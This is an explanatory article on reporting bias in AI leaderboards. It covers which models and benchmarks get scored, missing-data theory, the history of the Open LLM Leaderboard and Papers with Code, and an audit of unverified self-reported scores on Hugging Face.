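# Reporting bias in public AI leaderboards: which models and benchmarks get scored, and what that does to conclusions drawn from the scores

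## How models come to have public scores, and why most scores are missing

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by their scores on one or more benchmarks, or by users' votes. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 500 math problems with one point for each correct final answer. Hugging Face, a company that hosts many leaderboards, uses the word "arena" in its *Leaderboards documentation* for those on which people compare models and vote for the better one. Engineers use leaderboards to choose a model, and researchers and policymakers read them as a record of what AI can do.

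Nobody tests every model on every benchmark, so readers see only the scores that someone decided to produce and publish. Reporting bias is a systematic difference between the published scores and those that would exist if every model were tested on every benchmark. It is separate from test-set contamination, in which a model scores too high because its training data included the test, and from faulty questions, in which errors in the benchmark's answer key make the scores wrong.

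The table below is an invented example of a score matrix. Each row is a model, each column is a benchmark, and a cell is empty if nobody has published a score for that pair.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | General knowledge | Swahili reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Large | 81 | 74 | 88 | |
| Alder Small | 62 | 55 | 71 | |
| Alder Legal | | | 69 | |
| Birch | 58 | | | 64 |
| Cedar | | | | |

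Nine of the 20 cells hold a score, a fill rate of 45%. Seven of the nine scores belong to one model family, a group of models that share a developer's architecture or base model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. Alder Legal counts as part of the family even if a law firm made it by fine-tuning Alder Small (training it further on the firm's own material). Real matrices are much emptier. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) gathered public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks and filled 7.6% of the cells. Even a figure like that overstates coverage, because people who compile a matrix from published scores have no reason to add a row for a model that has none, such as Cedar.

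The bias comes from how cells get filled, rather than from the low fill rate itself. If cells were empty at random, the average of each column would still be about right, only less precise.

### The decisions behind one score

Suppose that a small university group built Birch, which scored 58 in mathematics. Anyone who wants to test Birch needs access to it, either by downloading its weights (the numbers that training produced) or by sending it questions through an API, a connection to servers that the developer controls. Outsiders therefore can't test models that a company keeps for internal use or that a developer has withdrawn. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025) reports that the Open Medical-LLM Leaderboard has an explicit rule to list only models that are still accessible, so that others can check the results. A developer can also change a model behind an API without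 telling anyone, so Hugging Face warns readers not to assume that an old score for a closed model still holds.

Someone must also pick the benchmark and decide to run Birch on it. On some leaderboards, only the operator can do this. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models runs HELM, a group of leaderboards that doesn't accept public submissions. Its staff choose which models from major laboratories and companies to test. Sayed and Schuldt worry that smaller labs and open-source projects will struggle to get recognition under this arrangement. In HELM's medical edition, 14 of the 35 benchmarks are private and another seven require approval, so the Birch group could not run the whole set itself and publish the results. Sayed and Schuldt also call the choice of benchmarks subjective. If nobody picks a test for a skill, the leaderboard will have no scores for it.

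To be scored, a model must also run on the leaderboard's software. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face ran for openly available models, accepted only models that a stable version of the company's transformers library could load. Models with new designs often come with their own loading code, which Hugging Face declined to run on its computers, citing safety and stability. The rule also excluded some models from well-known families. In xxyyy123, *Unable to submit Qwen based models*, a user reports that the submission form rejected the models because they needed custom code. When the user asked for an evaluation "in the background", the leaderboard's team restated the rule. Such a rule excludes models because of their design, so the missing scores could as easily be high as low.

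Running a benchmark costs money. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days, and Sayed and Schuldt say large organizations support most leaderboards because of the computing cost. Birch is likely to go unscored on expensive benchmarks because its makers have a small budget and few outsiders have heard of it and might pay for the run. Scores for models like Birch are therefore missing more often as benchmarks get more expensive.

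Finally, whoever ran the test has to publish the result. If the Birch group publishes the 58, it is a first-party score, one published by the model's own developer. If anyone else publishes it, including a rival that lists Birch for comparison, it is a third-party score. Developers run the same benchmarks repeatedly during development to compare versions of a model, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe the scores in a release as a small fraction of those runs. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) explains that the operators of the Open LLM Leaderboard tried to discourage selective reporting by making every submitted model's results public and allowing no later changes. These rules apply only after submission, so the Birch group could still test ten versions in private and submit the best.

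A published score can also disappear. In *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*, Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024) found 379 leaderboards on Hugging Face but discarded 101 of them because the pages kept failing with errors, even when rechecked every two weeks.

### A survey of 1,045 leaderboards

Zhao and colleagues conducted that survey, a broad count of whose models leaderboards accept, from January to October 2024. They searched GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code (a site that collected results from research papers and closed in 2025) for the word "leaderboard", and added other leaderboards they came across. They kept those that covered foundation models, which they defined as models with at least a billion parameters. After they removed duplicates and broken pages, 1,045 leaderboards remained.

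| Host | Leaderboards | Share of all | Accept model submissions | Accept new benchmarks or evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with Code | 566 | 54% | 566 | 0 |
| GitHub | 229 | 22% | 103 | 5 |
| Hugging Face | 180 | 17% | 99 | 8 |
| Independent sites | 148 | 14% | 77 | 7 |
| Spreadsheets | 4 | under 1% | 1 | 0 |
| All, each counted once | 1,045 | | 801 (76.65%) | 15 (1.44%) |

The rows add up to more than the total because 80 leaderboards had several hosts. "Model submissions" here covers a model's answers and finished scores as well as the model itself.

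The 76.65% of leaderboards that accepted submissions includes every leaderboard on Papers with Code, where any registered user could enter a score. Of the other 479, only 235 (49%) accepted submissions. Far fewer leaderboards were open to new tests, with only 15 of the 1,045 accepting a benchmark or an evaluator (the software or judge that does the scoring) from outside. Outsiders could therefore submit models much more easily than benchmarks, and someone with a new test in Swahili, for example, had almost nowhere to send it.

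An open submission form does not guarantee a score either, again because of money. Zhao and colleagues sorted the leaderboards by who does which part of the work. Nearly all of those on Papers with Code accepted scores that others had already computed, which costs the operator very little but relies on the senders for accuracy. Their counts imply that on 428 of the 479 other leaderboards, the operator or a judge acting for it ran the models on the benchmark. On about 93, some of them among the 428, contributors ran the benchmark themselves and sent in the answers for marking. Having contributors run the benchmark lets an operator handle more models, but it excludes people who cannot afford the run and lets contributors polish their answers before sending them. The survey counted submission channels but not how many of the submitted models ever got a score.

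### Three kinds of missing score

How much a missing score harms conclusions drawn from a leaderboard depends on why it is missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases, following Donald Rubin (1976). Let S be the score a model would get on a benchmark, X everything on record about the model and the benchmark (release date, developer, size, other published scores), and R = 1 if the score is public.

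Scores are *missing completely at random* if the chance that R = 1 is the same whatever S and X are. Kearns found what looks like a case of this on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where 181 of 4,576 models lacked complete results. Kearns checked for a connection with the models' size, publication date or overall performance, found none, and dropped the 181 from the analysis. If the gaps were accidental, dropping those models slightly reduces precision but introduces no bias. Answers to single questions can go missing in the same way. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) gives slow connections and exceeded rate limits as examples of failures that leave an answer missing.

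Scores are *missing at random* if the chance of publication does not depend on the score S once the recorded facts X are fixed: P(R = 1 | S, X) = P(R = 1 | X). The name misleads many people, as Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014) point out in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* In their example, doctors measure blood pressure less often in young, healthy patients, who also tend to have lower readings, so the missing readings tend to be lower than the recorded ones. But among patients of the same age and health, the missing and recorded readings may be similar.

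Suppose a leaderboard operator can test only 50 of 100 models and favours recent ones. Half of the 100 are old models that would average 40, and half are new models that would average 60. The operator tests 10 old models and 40 new ones, chosen at random within each group. The published average is 56, although the true average is 50. Anyone who knows the release dates can correct this by averaging within each group and weighting each group by its share of all 100 models, which gives half of 40 plus half of 60, or 50. This correction requires at least some scores from every group. Hugging Face stopped taking submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard on 13 March 2025, so there are no scores to reweight for models released after that date, even though the reason they are missing is documented.

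Scores are *missing not at random* if their chance of being published depends on the scores themselves, even after accounting for all recorded information. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) studies a clear leaderboard example, in which a developer privately scores several variants of a model and submits the best. Even if the variants share a developer, base model and release date, only the highest score becomes public.

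Reweighting cannot undo this. Suppose that in the example of the 100 models, developers rather than a lottery chose which 10 of the new models' scores to keep private, and they withheld poor scores averaging 30. The true average would now be 47, but the published table would be the same as before, so reweighting would still give 50. *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (Nabi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula that can in principle recover the full set of scores. It divides the frequency of each published score by the chance that such a score gets published. For example, if developers publish every 80 but only half of their 40s, an analyst should count each published 40 twice. An analyst can work out that chance from the record when scores are missing at random, but when they are missing not at random, it depends on scores that only the developers have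 seen.

An analyst cannot tell from the published data whether scores are missing at random or not at random. Bhaskaran and Smeeth call missing at random a "fundamentally untestable assumption", because a test would need the missing values. Molenberghs and colleagues proved a stronger result in 2008. As *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations* (2021) summarizes it, for every model of the data in which values are missing at random, another in which they are missing not at random fits the observed data equally well. The evidence has to come from knowing how the scores came about. A software rule or an operator's preference for big laboratories determines which scores appear through facts that are, or could be, on record, whereas a developer who looks at a result before deciding whether to release it is acting on the score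 itself.

Nabi and colleagues list three things analysts do when scores are missing not at random, each with a drawback. Analysts can add assumptions about how the gaps arise that are strong enough to make the answer computable. They can accept bounds instead of a single answer. In the example, with scores from 0 to 100 and nothing known about the 50 missing ones, the true average lies somewhere between 28 and 78, a range that is safe to report but too wide to be of much use. Or they can do a sensitivity analysis, which estimates how severe the hidden selection would have to be before a conclusion fails.

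Yang and Chen take this last approach. Every benchmark score depends partly on luck, and the highest score among many variants tends to be a lucky one. Variants that succeed and fail on the same questions share most of their luck, so trying many of them inflates the best score less. Outsiders don't know how many variants were tried or how similar they are, so they can't apply a fixed correction. Yang and Chen instead compute, for each assumed level of similarity, the largest number of hidden variants for which a model's lead would still hold up. In one illustration, a lead holds up with as many as 17 hidden variants if their scores correlate at 0.56 or more, but not with 27. The method does not cover a developer that keeps building new variants in response to its benchmark results.

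Yang and Chen found that hidden variants rarely determined whether one model's lead over the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard was statistically significant. Of 394 such leads, 391 were too small to pass an ordinary significance test even assuming that developers had hidden no variants. Among the leads that did pass, the third-ranked model's was no longer significant if its developer had tried three or more variants, while one on the leaderboard's second version remained significant under every adjustment they report.

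## Which models and tests the Open LLM Leaderboard covered

Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard's tests itself, so every model was given the same ones. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4,287 models submitted to the second version by 13 March 2025 (Kearns's copy of the data had 4,576). Each of the six benchmarks had results for at least 4,237 of them, and 98.9% of all model-benchmark pairs had a score, compared with 7.6% in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix. With so few scores missing, any skew in the leaderboard came from which models and tests were included.

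### Two versions, two sets of tests

According to *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, Hugging Face's June 2024 announcement of the leaderboard's second version, a team at the company had tried a year earlier to reproduce the results of several published models and found it nearly impossible. Papers and marketing material gave scores without the code used to produce them, and often used whatever prompts suited the model best. The team therefore built the leaderboard, asking every model the same questions in the same order with the same software.

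Each version ranked models by their average on six benchmarks. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) lists those of the first version.

| Version | Benchmark | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ARC | School science questions |
| 1 | HellaSwag | Choosing the likeliest continuation of a scene |
| 1 | MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects |
| 1 | TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions |
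| 1 | Winogrande | Working out which noun fits a sentence |
| 1 | GSM8K | Grade-school word problems |
| 2 | MMLU-Pro | A harder MMLU with ten answer choices |
| 2 | GPQA | Graduate-level science questions |
| 2 | MuSR | Long puzzles, such as murder mysteries |
| 2 | MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in a set from high-school competitions |
| 2 | IFEval | Obeying explicit instructions, such as to include a given word |
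| 2 | BBH | 23 hard tasks, from arithmetic to detecting sarcasm |

Hugging Face gave three reasons for replacing the first set of benchmarks. Models had reached the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC. Some newer models had probably trained on test questions or close copies of them, especially from GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Some benchmarks also had errors. For example, the GSM8K software treated a colon as the end of an answer, which penalized many wordy models.

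Hugging Face also changed how it averaged the scores. The second version rescales each score so that random guessing earns 0 and a perfect result earns 100. A raw score of 50% on a test with two answer choices therefore becomes 0. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A scores 0 on an open-ended test and 52 on a two-choice test, while model B scores 10 and 40. A leads on the raw averages, 26 to 25, but B leads after rescaling because A's 52 is barely better than guessing.

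The two versions had no benchmarks in common. Hugging Face first filled the new table with models that it and its users had handpicked, and relied on new submissions for the rest. It moved the old results to its *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive*, whose main table has about 7,260 rows. A model that appears only in the archive has no score comparable to those in the second version.

### What Hugging Face agreed to run

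People could submit any model with public weights that loaded in the transformers library. From January 2024, models also needed a license tag and a model card, a page that describes the model. Hardy and colleagues note that Hugging Face moved models without them into a "deleted" category hidden from the main view.

Hugging Face ran the tests on spare capacity in its researchers' computing cluster. For the first version of the leaderboard, it took models in order of submission, and some users submitted many variants at once. For the second version, it let logged-in users vote on what to run next. It also gave priority to a "maintainer's choice" list, which included Meta, Google, Mistral, the research collective EleutherAI and some individual users. Hugging Face said that if a model got enough votes while the cluster was full, it might run that model in place of its own internal jobs.

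Both changes favored models people had already heard of. But voters had not seen the models' scores on these tests, and Hugging Face saved the votes, so the gaps in the scores are closer to missing at random than to missing not at random.

Most models on the leaderboard were small. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) used all 1,232 models then listed, which ranged from 1 million to 180 billion parameters (weights), with a median of 13 billion. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac) used data from March 2024. Of the 577 models whose sizes it analyzed, only ten had more than 80 billion parameters, and the median was 7.24 billion. A trend line fitted to such data mainly describes models that run on one good graphics card and is weak evidence about the largest ones.

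### Many rows from a few base models

According to Clémentine Fourrier, who led Hugging Face's evaluation work, the leaderboard covered 11,000 models over two years. Hardy and colleagues point out that many of these were fine-tunes, merges or quantizations (copies that store the weights less precisely to save memory) of a small number of base models.

A merge combines the weights of existing models. *Language Models are Super Mario* describes a merge called supermario_v1, made from NeuralBeagle14-7B and Turdus, which both derive from Beagle14-7B. The method takes the changes that separate each fine-tuned model from their common starting point, deletes a random 30% of them and enlarges the rest to compensate. It then multiplies the changes from both models by 0.8 and adds them to the original weights. Merging this way requires no further training, so one person with a modest computer can produce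 many merges and submit them all. The paper compares supermario_v1 with the models it came from, but it has no leaderboard results for Turdus and gives those of Beagle14-7B instead.

Hugging Face reported that some high-ranking models had gone through more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning or merging, and that many of the models it had tested had few users. It also warns in its documentation that merged models tend to score higher than their actual performance.

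Hardy and colleagues sort the second version's submissions into 54 model families and 714 Hugging Face accounts. The averages are about 79 models per family and six per account, though the distribution is surely uneven. A single base model can have many descendants. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), which studies how to predict a model's performance from its ancestry, uses 143 models from the family of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B alone. Fine-tuning across Hugging Face as a whole is also concentrated on a few developers' models. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* counts fine-tuned models with more than five downloads and finds that, over 2025, a growing share were based on models from five developers: Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Google and DeepSeek.

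An average over all rows is therefore mostly an average over modified versions of popular base models, and it also depends on who made them. Hardy and colleagues split the variation in scores by source and attribute about 9% to the contributor and 4% to the architecture. They don't interpret the 9% as an effect of the person, because accounts also differ in training data, computing budget and methods that nobody recorded. Still, the averages could have been different if a few prolific accounts had not submitted models.

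### Closed models, other media and other languages

Hugging Face tested models by downloading them, so the leaderboard could not include closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. It showed which open model did best on its tests, but not how far that model was behind the best closed ones.

All 12 benchmarks used text, so the leaderboard did not measure whether a model could also read images. Ilić and Gignac wanted to compare models on the abilities that human intelligence tests cover, but found no benchmarks on the leaderboard for visual processing, short-term memory or processing speed.

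The tests were in English too, and Hugging Face's documentation describes the leaderboard as a way to find the best base models in English. People also submitted models built for other languages. Ilić's table of 25 randomly chosen examples includes clibrain/Llama-2-ft-instruct-es, whose name ends in the code for Spanish. Its general score was 1.24 standard deviations below the average. Its row was complete but included no measure of how well it handled Spanish. This kind of gap doesn't affect the fill rate, which counts only the columns that exist.

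### Rescoring every model in February 2025

One large advantage of central testing became clear when Hugging Face found a fault in its leaderboard's mathematics scores, which *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes.

The test, which Hugging Face also calls MATH-Hard, had 1,324 problems. Each prompt included five worked examples, and the model had to end its answer with a set sentence that gave the result and added "I hope it is correct". A program extracted the result, converted it to a mathematical expression and compared it with the answer key. Each step could fail on a correct answer. If the model phrased its last sentence differently, the program found no answer. It also could not convert some intervals and matrices, and it treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers.

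Hugging Face replaced the program with a better one, Math-Verify, and re-evaluated all 3,751 models submitted since June 2024. The average model gained 61 problems, or 4.66 percentage points. The gains differed greatly between families, because models from one family tend to write their answers the same way. Scores more than doubled for Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek models, which usually put the final answer in a box. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics ranking, and Qwen derivatives took nearly all the places just below. The first four places in the overall ranking stayed the same, but many other models rose by 200 places or more.

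First-party scores helped expose the error, because Hugging Face looked into the Qwen models after their results came out oddly low compared with what their developer reported. A reader who trusted only the independent leaderboard would have underrated Qwen for eight months.

The repair took three changed lines of code and a new run of every model. In a table compiled from many publishers, each publisher would have to repeat its own tests, and the table would mix corrected and uncorrected scores until all of them had. The Open LLM Leaderboard corrected only its live table, so copies of the data downloaded before February 2025 still contain the old scores.

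### Retirement in March 2025

A month later the leaderboard closed. In a post on Hugging Face's site on 14 March, the day after the last submissions, the user burtenshaw called it "completed, retired, dead". The post gives no reason for the timing, but in it burtenshaw argues that a set of community-run leaderboards is more sustainable than "leaning on a single company to evaluate all LLMs". This argument fits Hugging Face's earlier remarks about limited computing capacity.

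The alternatives that burtenshaw recommended mostly covered things the old leaderboard had left out, such as human preferences, models that process images, and agents. They were less useful to people who fine-tune models at home. One commenter under the post complained that the remaining leaderboards contained only the big providers' models, leaving independent developers nowhere to compare their own. Hugging Face does display scores that model authors report themselves, but no single operator runs the same tests on all the models.

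### Does one factor explain the scores?

The leaderboard's table has thousands of rows and hardly any gaps, which makes it attractive to statisticians. Several have used it to ask whether language models have something like general intelligence. The usual method is factor analysis, which looks for unobserved quantities that would account for the correlations between tests. Each test has a loading on each factor, which in the simplest case is the correlation between the two. The squared loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor explains, and the average of the squared loadings is the share for the whole set of tests.

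In 2023 Ilić applied the method to all 1,232 models, and one factor explained 85.4% of the variance. The choice of tests probably raised that figure. Ilić started with 60 subtests, 57 of them from MMLU, and kept only those on which at least 80% of the models scored 26% or more, just above chance. About a third met this threshold. The filter was a sensible way to remove noise, but it also removed the hardest subjects, where scores would have correlated less with the rest. College mathematics, with an average score of 31%, only just met the threshold and had the second-lowest factor loading.

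Ilić and Gignac's later study, published in 2024, found that a general factor explained less of the variance, 65.6%. They chose 12 tests to represent four kinds of ability, and all the tests correlated positively with one another, by 0.73 on average. The percentage is the sum of the squared loadings on the general factor, 7.87, divided by the number of tests. In people, a general factor typically explains 40 to 50%.

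Near-duplicate models could produce a result like this on their own. If a leaderboard contained one weak base model, one strong one and a hundred light fine-tunes of each, a chart of scores on any two tests would show two tight clusters, one at the bottom left and one at the top right. The correlation across all 202 models would be close to 1, but it would reflect only the difference between the two base models.

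Ilić and Gignac expected this objection and filtered their data, which began with 3,862 models:

| Step | Models left |
|---|---|
| Download of 8 March 2024 | 3,862 |
| Remove near-copies found by a clustering algorithm | 2,680 |
| Remove models no longer on the site, and one duplicate name | 2,415 |
| Then either remove models that look unoriginal, judging by name and size | 1,599 |
| Or remove models of equal size whose names are within 20 single-character edits | 591 |

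They report the results for the 591 models and say the other two samples gave highly similar results. They also argue that models with the same architecture can still differ in many ways, including training time, data and how they split text into pieces.

The agreement between samples is their best evidence that duplicates did not create the general factor. If duplicates had created it, cutting the sample from 2,415 models to 591 should have weakened it. The agreement also suggests that the drop from 85% to 66% between the two studies came more from the different tests and statistical model than from removing duplicates. Their argument about training differences is weaker, because a fine-tune inherits most of those features from its base model. The strictest filter also compares names rather than weights, so two merges of the same parent models would both stay in the sample if their names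 were long and different enough. The 591 models are less alike than the original 3,862, but they are still not independent of each other.

The estimates of Hardy and colleagues for the second version give an idea of how much relatedness matters. In their main analysis they divide the models into 119 groups by architecture and generation. Their figures imply that the scores of two models from the same group on the same benchmark correlate at about 0.12 if the models come from different accounts and had different kinds of tuning. If the account and the kind of tuning are also the same, the correlation is about 0.74. A standard formula for clustered samples turns this into an effective sample size:

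effective size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of models, m is the number per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With 4,287 models, 36 per group and a correlation of 0.12, the effective size is roughly 800, so the leaderboard's models give an average score about as precise as 800 unrelated models would. Accounting for shared accounts and unequal group sizes lowers that number.

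Hardy and colleagues still find a strong general factor when they analyze answers to individual questions. They compared six possible structures and preferred one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark, though they caution that structures of this type tend to exaggerate the general factor in human data. They then estimated each model's general ability, accounting for its size, its tuning and the account it came from, and compared the new ranking with the published one. The published ranking was a reasonable guide to which models were strong but a poor guide to which was best. Its rank correlation with the new ranking was 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% stayed in that group.

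## Results that authors report themselves on Papers with Code and Hugging Face

Unlike the Open LLM Leaderboard, many leaderboards rely on scores that developers report themselves. Papers with Code took these scores from research papers, and since February 2026 Hugging Face has taken them from the pages where developers publish their models.

### How results reached Papers with Code

Papers with Code linked machine learning papers to their code and ranked the papers' methods in a separate leaderboard for each task and dataset. Anyone could add a result that had appeared in a preprint, a journal or conference proceedings, according to *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021). Once someone had added a dataset, the site's software searched for other papers that used it. The site had 1,500 leaderboards in an early count that Coursera attributes to the site's co-creator,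 Robert Stojnic. By 2024, Zhao and colleagues could download 7,539, at least 80 of which had no scores.

A result therefore reached a table only if its authors published it and someone entered it or the software found it. Authors had most reason to publish results that beat earlier ones. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, note that higher accuracy counts on a leaderboard only if it improves a model's rank. In their example, a very simple model scores 78% on a task, a small neural network 81% and a large one 92%. Many users would be happy with a light model that scores about 85%, but the leaderboard gives nobody a reason to build one. On the leaderboard for SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most of the submitted models were large and scored above 85%. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky add that reviewers may reject a paper whose model doesn't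 set a record.

Meta, which owned Papers with Code, shut it down in July 2025. CodeSOTA, a site that hopes to replace it, gives the date as 24 or 25 July in its *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*. Researchers can still download the old data, but nobody maintains the tables. In June 2026 Niels Rogge, of Hugging Face's open-source team, announced a revival that uses AI agents to extract results from papers. At that point Rogge had processed only "high-impact papers" already known to hold the best results, so the new tables began with top results.

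### What a table of best results leaves out

*METALEAD* (Timmer, Bölücü and Wan, 2026) shows how much a table leaves out when it records only the best results. It covers the same 43 papers as SciLead, an earlier collection of their best results, but records every result.

| | Best results only | All results |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 295 | 3,568 |
| Median per paper | 6 | 61 |
| Test datasets | 71 | 160 |
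| Leaderboards | 27 | 283 |

The best results made up only 8% of the total. (The last row makes the difference look larger than it is, because Timmer and colleagues also made a separate leaderboard for each training dataset.) More than half of the results, 1,919, were for baselines, the existing or simpler methods that authors include for comparison. Another 809 were for a paper's proposed method, and 840 for variations on it.

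When authors run somebody else's model themselves as a baseline, the result is an independent check on that model. Baselines also let readers judge whether a new method beat strong or weak competition. A table of best results omits both kinds of information.

Without the variations, readers can't see how many attempts the best result came from. Timmer and colleagues mention a 2018 paper that proposes four versions of a model without making clear whether one is the main one. Suppose the four were equally good and luck shifted each measured score independently, with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score would then be about one point too high on average, and readers who saw only that score couldn't tell.

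MetaLead also records training data and test data separately. Earlier collections name only one dataset per result, so a reader cannot tell whether a model was tested on data like its training data or on something new.

When a table omits a score because the same paper reported a better one, that score is missing not at random. Unlike the results of private tests, these scores can be recovered from the papers, but that would take a great deal of time. Timmer and colleagues annotated 43 papers by hand, while Papers with Code had linked more than 60,000 papers to its datasets by 2021. Results that authors left out of their papers cannot be recovered this way.

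### Many papers, few datasets

Koch and colleagues used the site's records, downloaded in June 2021, to study which datasets researchers chose. They analyzed trends from 2015 to 2020, so their findings describe the field before ChatGPT. Their main analysis covered 133 broad tasks, such as image generation, in which 26,691 papers used 2,063 datasets a total of 49,008 times. These counts include papers whose results did not appear on a leaderboard.

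For each task, they calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure that economists apply to incomes. It is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. If xᵢ is the number of times papers used dataset i, and there are n datasets, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ)

Koch and colleagues multiply G by n/(n − 1) to correct for small-sample bias. For example, if papers on a task used five datasets 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 times, G would be 0.5 and the corrected value 0.625. The median task in 2020 had a corrected value of 0.60, so its papers were spread across datasets about as unevenly as in this example.

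Concentration also grew between 2015 and 2020, with the Gini coefficient rising by 0.113 in a regression that accounted for each task's size and age. The rise was smaller in language processing than elsewhere. A shortage of new datasets doesn't explain the growth. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets had been created for that task, but papers used a dataset from another task 57.8% of the time. Only 7.5% of image generation papers used a dataset designed for image generation.

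Datasets from twelve institutions, most of them Western, accounted for more than half of 43,140 dataset uses. This gave those institutions a large influence over what the field measured. In face recognition, companies, the US military and the Chinese government were the sole funders of four of the eight leading datasets. Two of the eight, MegaFace and MS-Celeb-1M, have since been withdrawn, which makes it hard to compare later models with those already scored on these datasets.

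### Why a popular dataset may attract more scores

Suppose a team has built an image classifier and has time to test it on only one dataset. Dataset A has 200 published scores and dataset B has three. Testing on A lets the team compare its result with 200 others without running those models, and reviewers will recognize the test. To use B, the team would have to run the competing models itself and explain why B matters. It picks A, which gives the next team slightly more reason to do the same. B continues to have few published scores, even though it may be the better test for the team's purpose.

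Koch and colleagues suggest that a loop like this exists, and call it a "Matthew effect", the sociologists' term for the rich getting richer. They think it also benefits the institutions behind successful datasets. Their data fit this explanation but do not test it. As they acknowledge, a field needs some agreement on its tests, and only a few institutions can collect data such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars. Papers might also concentrate on certain datasets because those datasets are better. The site's software could have contributed too, since it searched for further uses only of datasets that someone had already added.

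Koch and colleagues could not show that existing scores attract new ones, because they had no comparison of similar datasets that began with different numbers of scores for reasons unrelated to quality. They also left out datasets used only by their creators, so inequality across all datasets was probably greater than they report.

If the loop is real, it mostly affects which tests have scores, not whether the scores on a given test are too high, because a team that picks dataset A since others used it doesn't know how its model will perform there. Readers who treat the well-filled tables as a summary of what models can do will miss the skills that only the unpopular datasets measure. A team that tries both datasets and publishes only the better result also biases the scores.

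### How Hugging Face builds leaderboards from model pages

On Hugging Face, each model has a repository, a folder of files with a record of every change. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) announced on 4 February that these repositories could also hold benchmark scores. A developer reports a score by adding a short text file to the model's repository. Hugging Face's software collects the scores from across the site into a leaderboard on the benchmark's page.

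According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, the file needs only the name of the benchmark, the task within it and the score. A date, a link to the source and notes on the test conditions are optional. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) presents the record of changes as a strength because readers can see when a score was altered. But the scores are less comparable than those from central testing, because neighboring scores may come from different software, prompts and numbers of attempts.

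Hugging Face still has some control over which benchmarks get a leaderboard, because it must approve each one. Developers decide which of the approved benchmarks to report. Anyone else can propose a score for a model by submitting a change to its repository. The score appears with a "community" label while the proposal is open, so a model's owner could presumably remove an unwelcome score by closing the proposal.

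Some scores also carry a "verified" label, which requires the submitter to run the test on Hugging Face's computing service using Inspect AI, an open-source evaluation program. The run produces a cryptographic token, which goes into the results file. The token makes it hard to invent a score, but it does not prevent selective reporting or test-set contamination. It proves only that one run took place, and another run may give a different score if the model's answers vary. Hugging Face's launch announcement overstates this when it says that verified badges "prove that the results can be reproduced".

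EvalEval's *Get a verified checkmark* describes a separate site that displays evaluation data from many sources, where "verified" has a weaker meaning. The site marks results as verified if they arrive through the Hugging Face account of the organization they come from. This confirms who sent the score, but not how they got it.

### An audit that found no verified scores

In October 2026 the Korean company VIDRAFT checked how many scores on Hugging Face's official boards had the verified label. Of 49 official benchmarks, 44 had at least one score. The boards for those 44 contained 1,108 rows from 102 organizations, and none of the rows was verified. VIDRAFT published these findings in Korean on dev.to, a blogging site for programmers, and *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face* (Blanco, 2026) summarizes them.

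VIDRAFT also develops models that appear on these boards, and it held first place on 11 of the 44 under the name FINAL-Bench. A month earlier, *비드래프트 '다윈-180B-RSI', 허깅페이스 5개 벤치마크 1위* (이, 2026) reported the company's announcement that its model Darwin-180B-RSI led five Hugging Face boards. The model's 94.44% on the science test GPQA is also the top score for that test in the audit.

This conflict of interest matters little for the main finding, which counts against VIDRAFT's own 11 first places as much as anyone else's. Anyone can also repeat the count, because Hugging Face makes the data available without a login. A comparison that favors the company calls for more caution. All 11 of its leading entries had notes on how the test was run, compared with 17 of the 33 from other organizations.

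Eight months after the launch, none of these results had gone through verification, the one procedure that would give readers more than the submitter's word. The scores could still be correct, but the source links don't independently confirm them. Seven of VIDRAFT's 11 leading entries link to the company's own model pages, and the other four link to outside pages about the benchmarks, which do not establish who ran the tests.

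Even if all the scores were accurate, some of the rankings would mean very little. Four of VIDRAFT's leads were smaller than half a point. On MMLU-Pro, its model scored 88.12 and the runner-up 88.00. Blanco gives a standard error of about 0.42 points for this difference, which assumes that the two scores are independent. The real uncertainty is probably smaller because both models answered the same 12,032 questions, but not by enough to make the lead of about 14 questions statistically significant. For that, there could be no more than about 54 questions that only one model got right, which is very unlikely when each missed more than 1,400.

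Scores also depend on how attempts are counted. VIDRAFT's model has a perfect 100 on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, but it answered each problem 16 times and only the most common answer counted. Its average over single attempts was 98.75. The best rival has 97.70. If that is also a single-attempt average, the like-for-like lead is about one point instead of 2.3.

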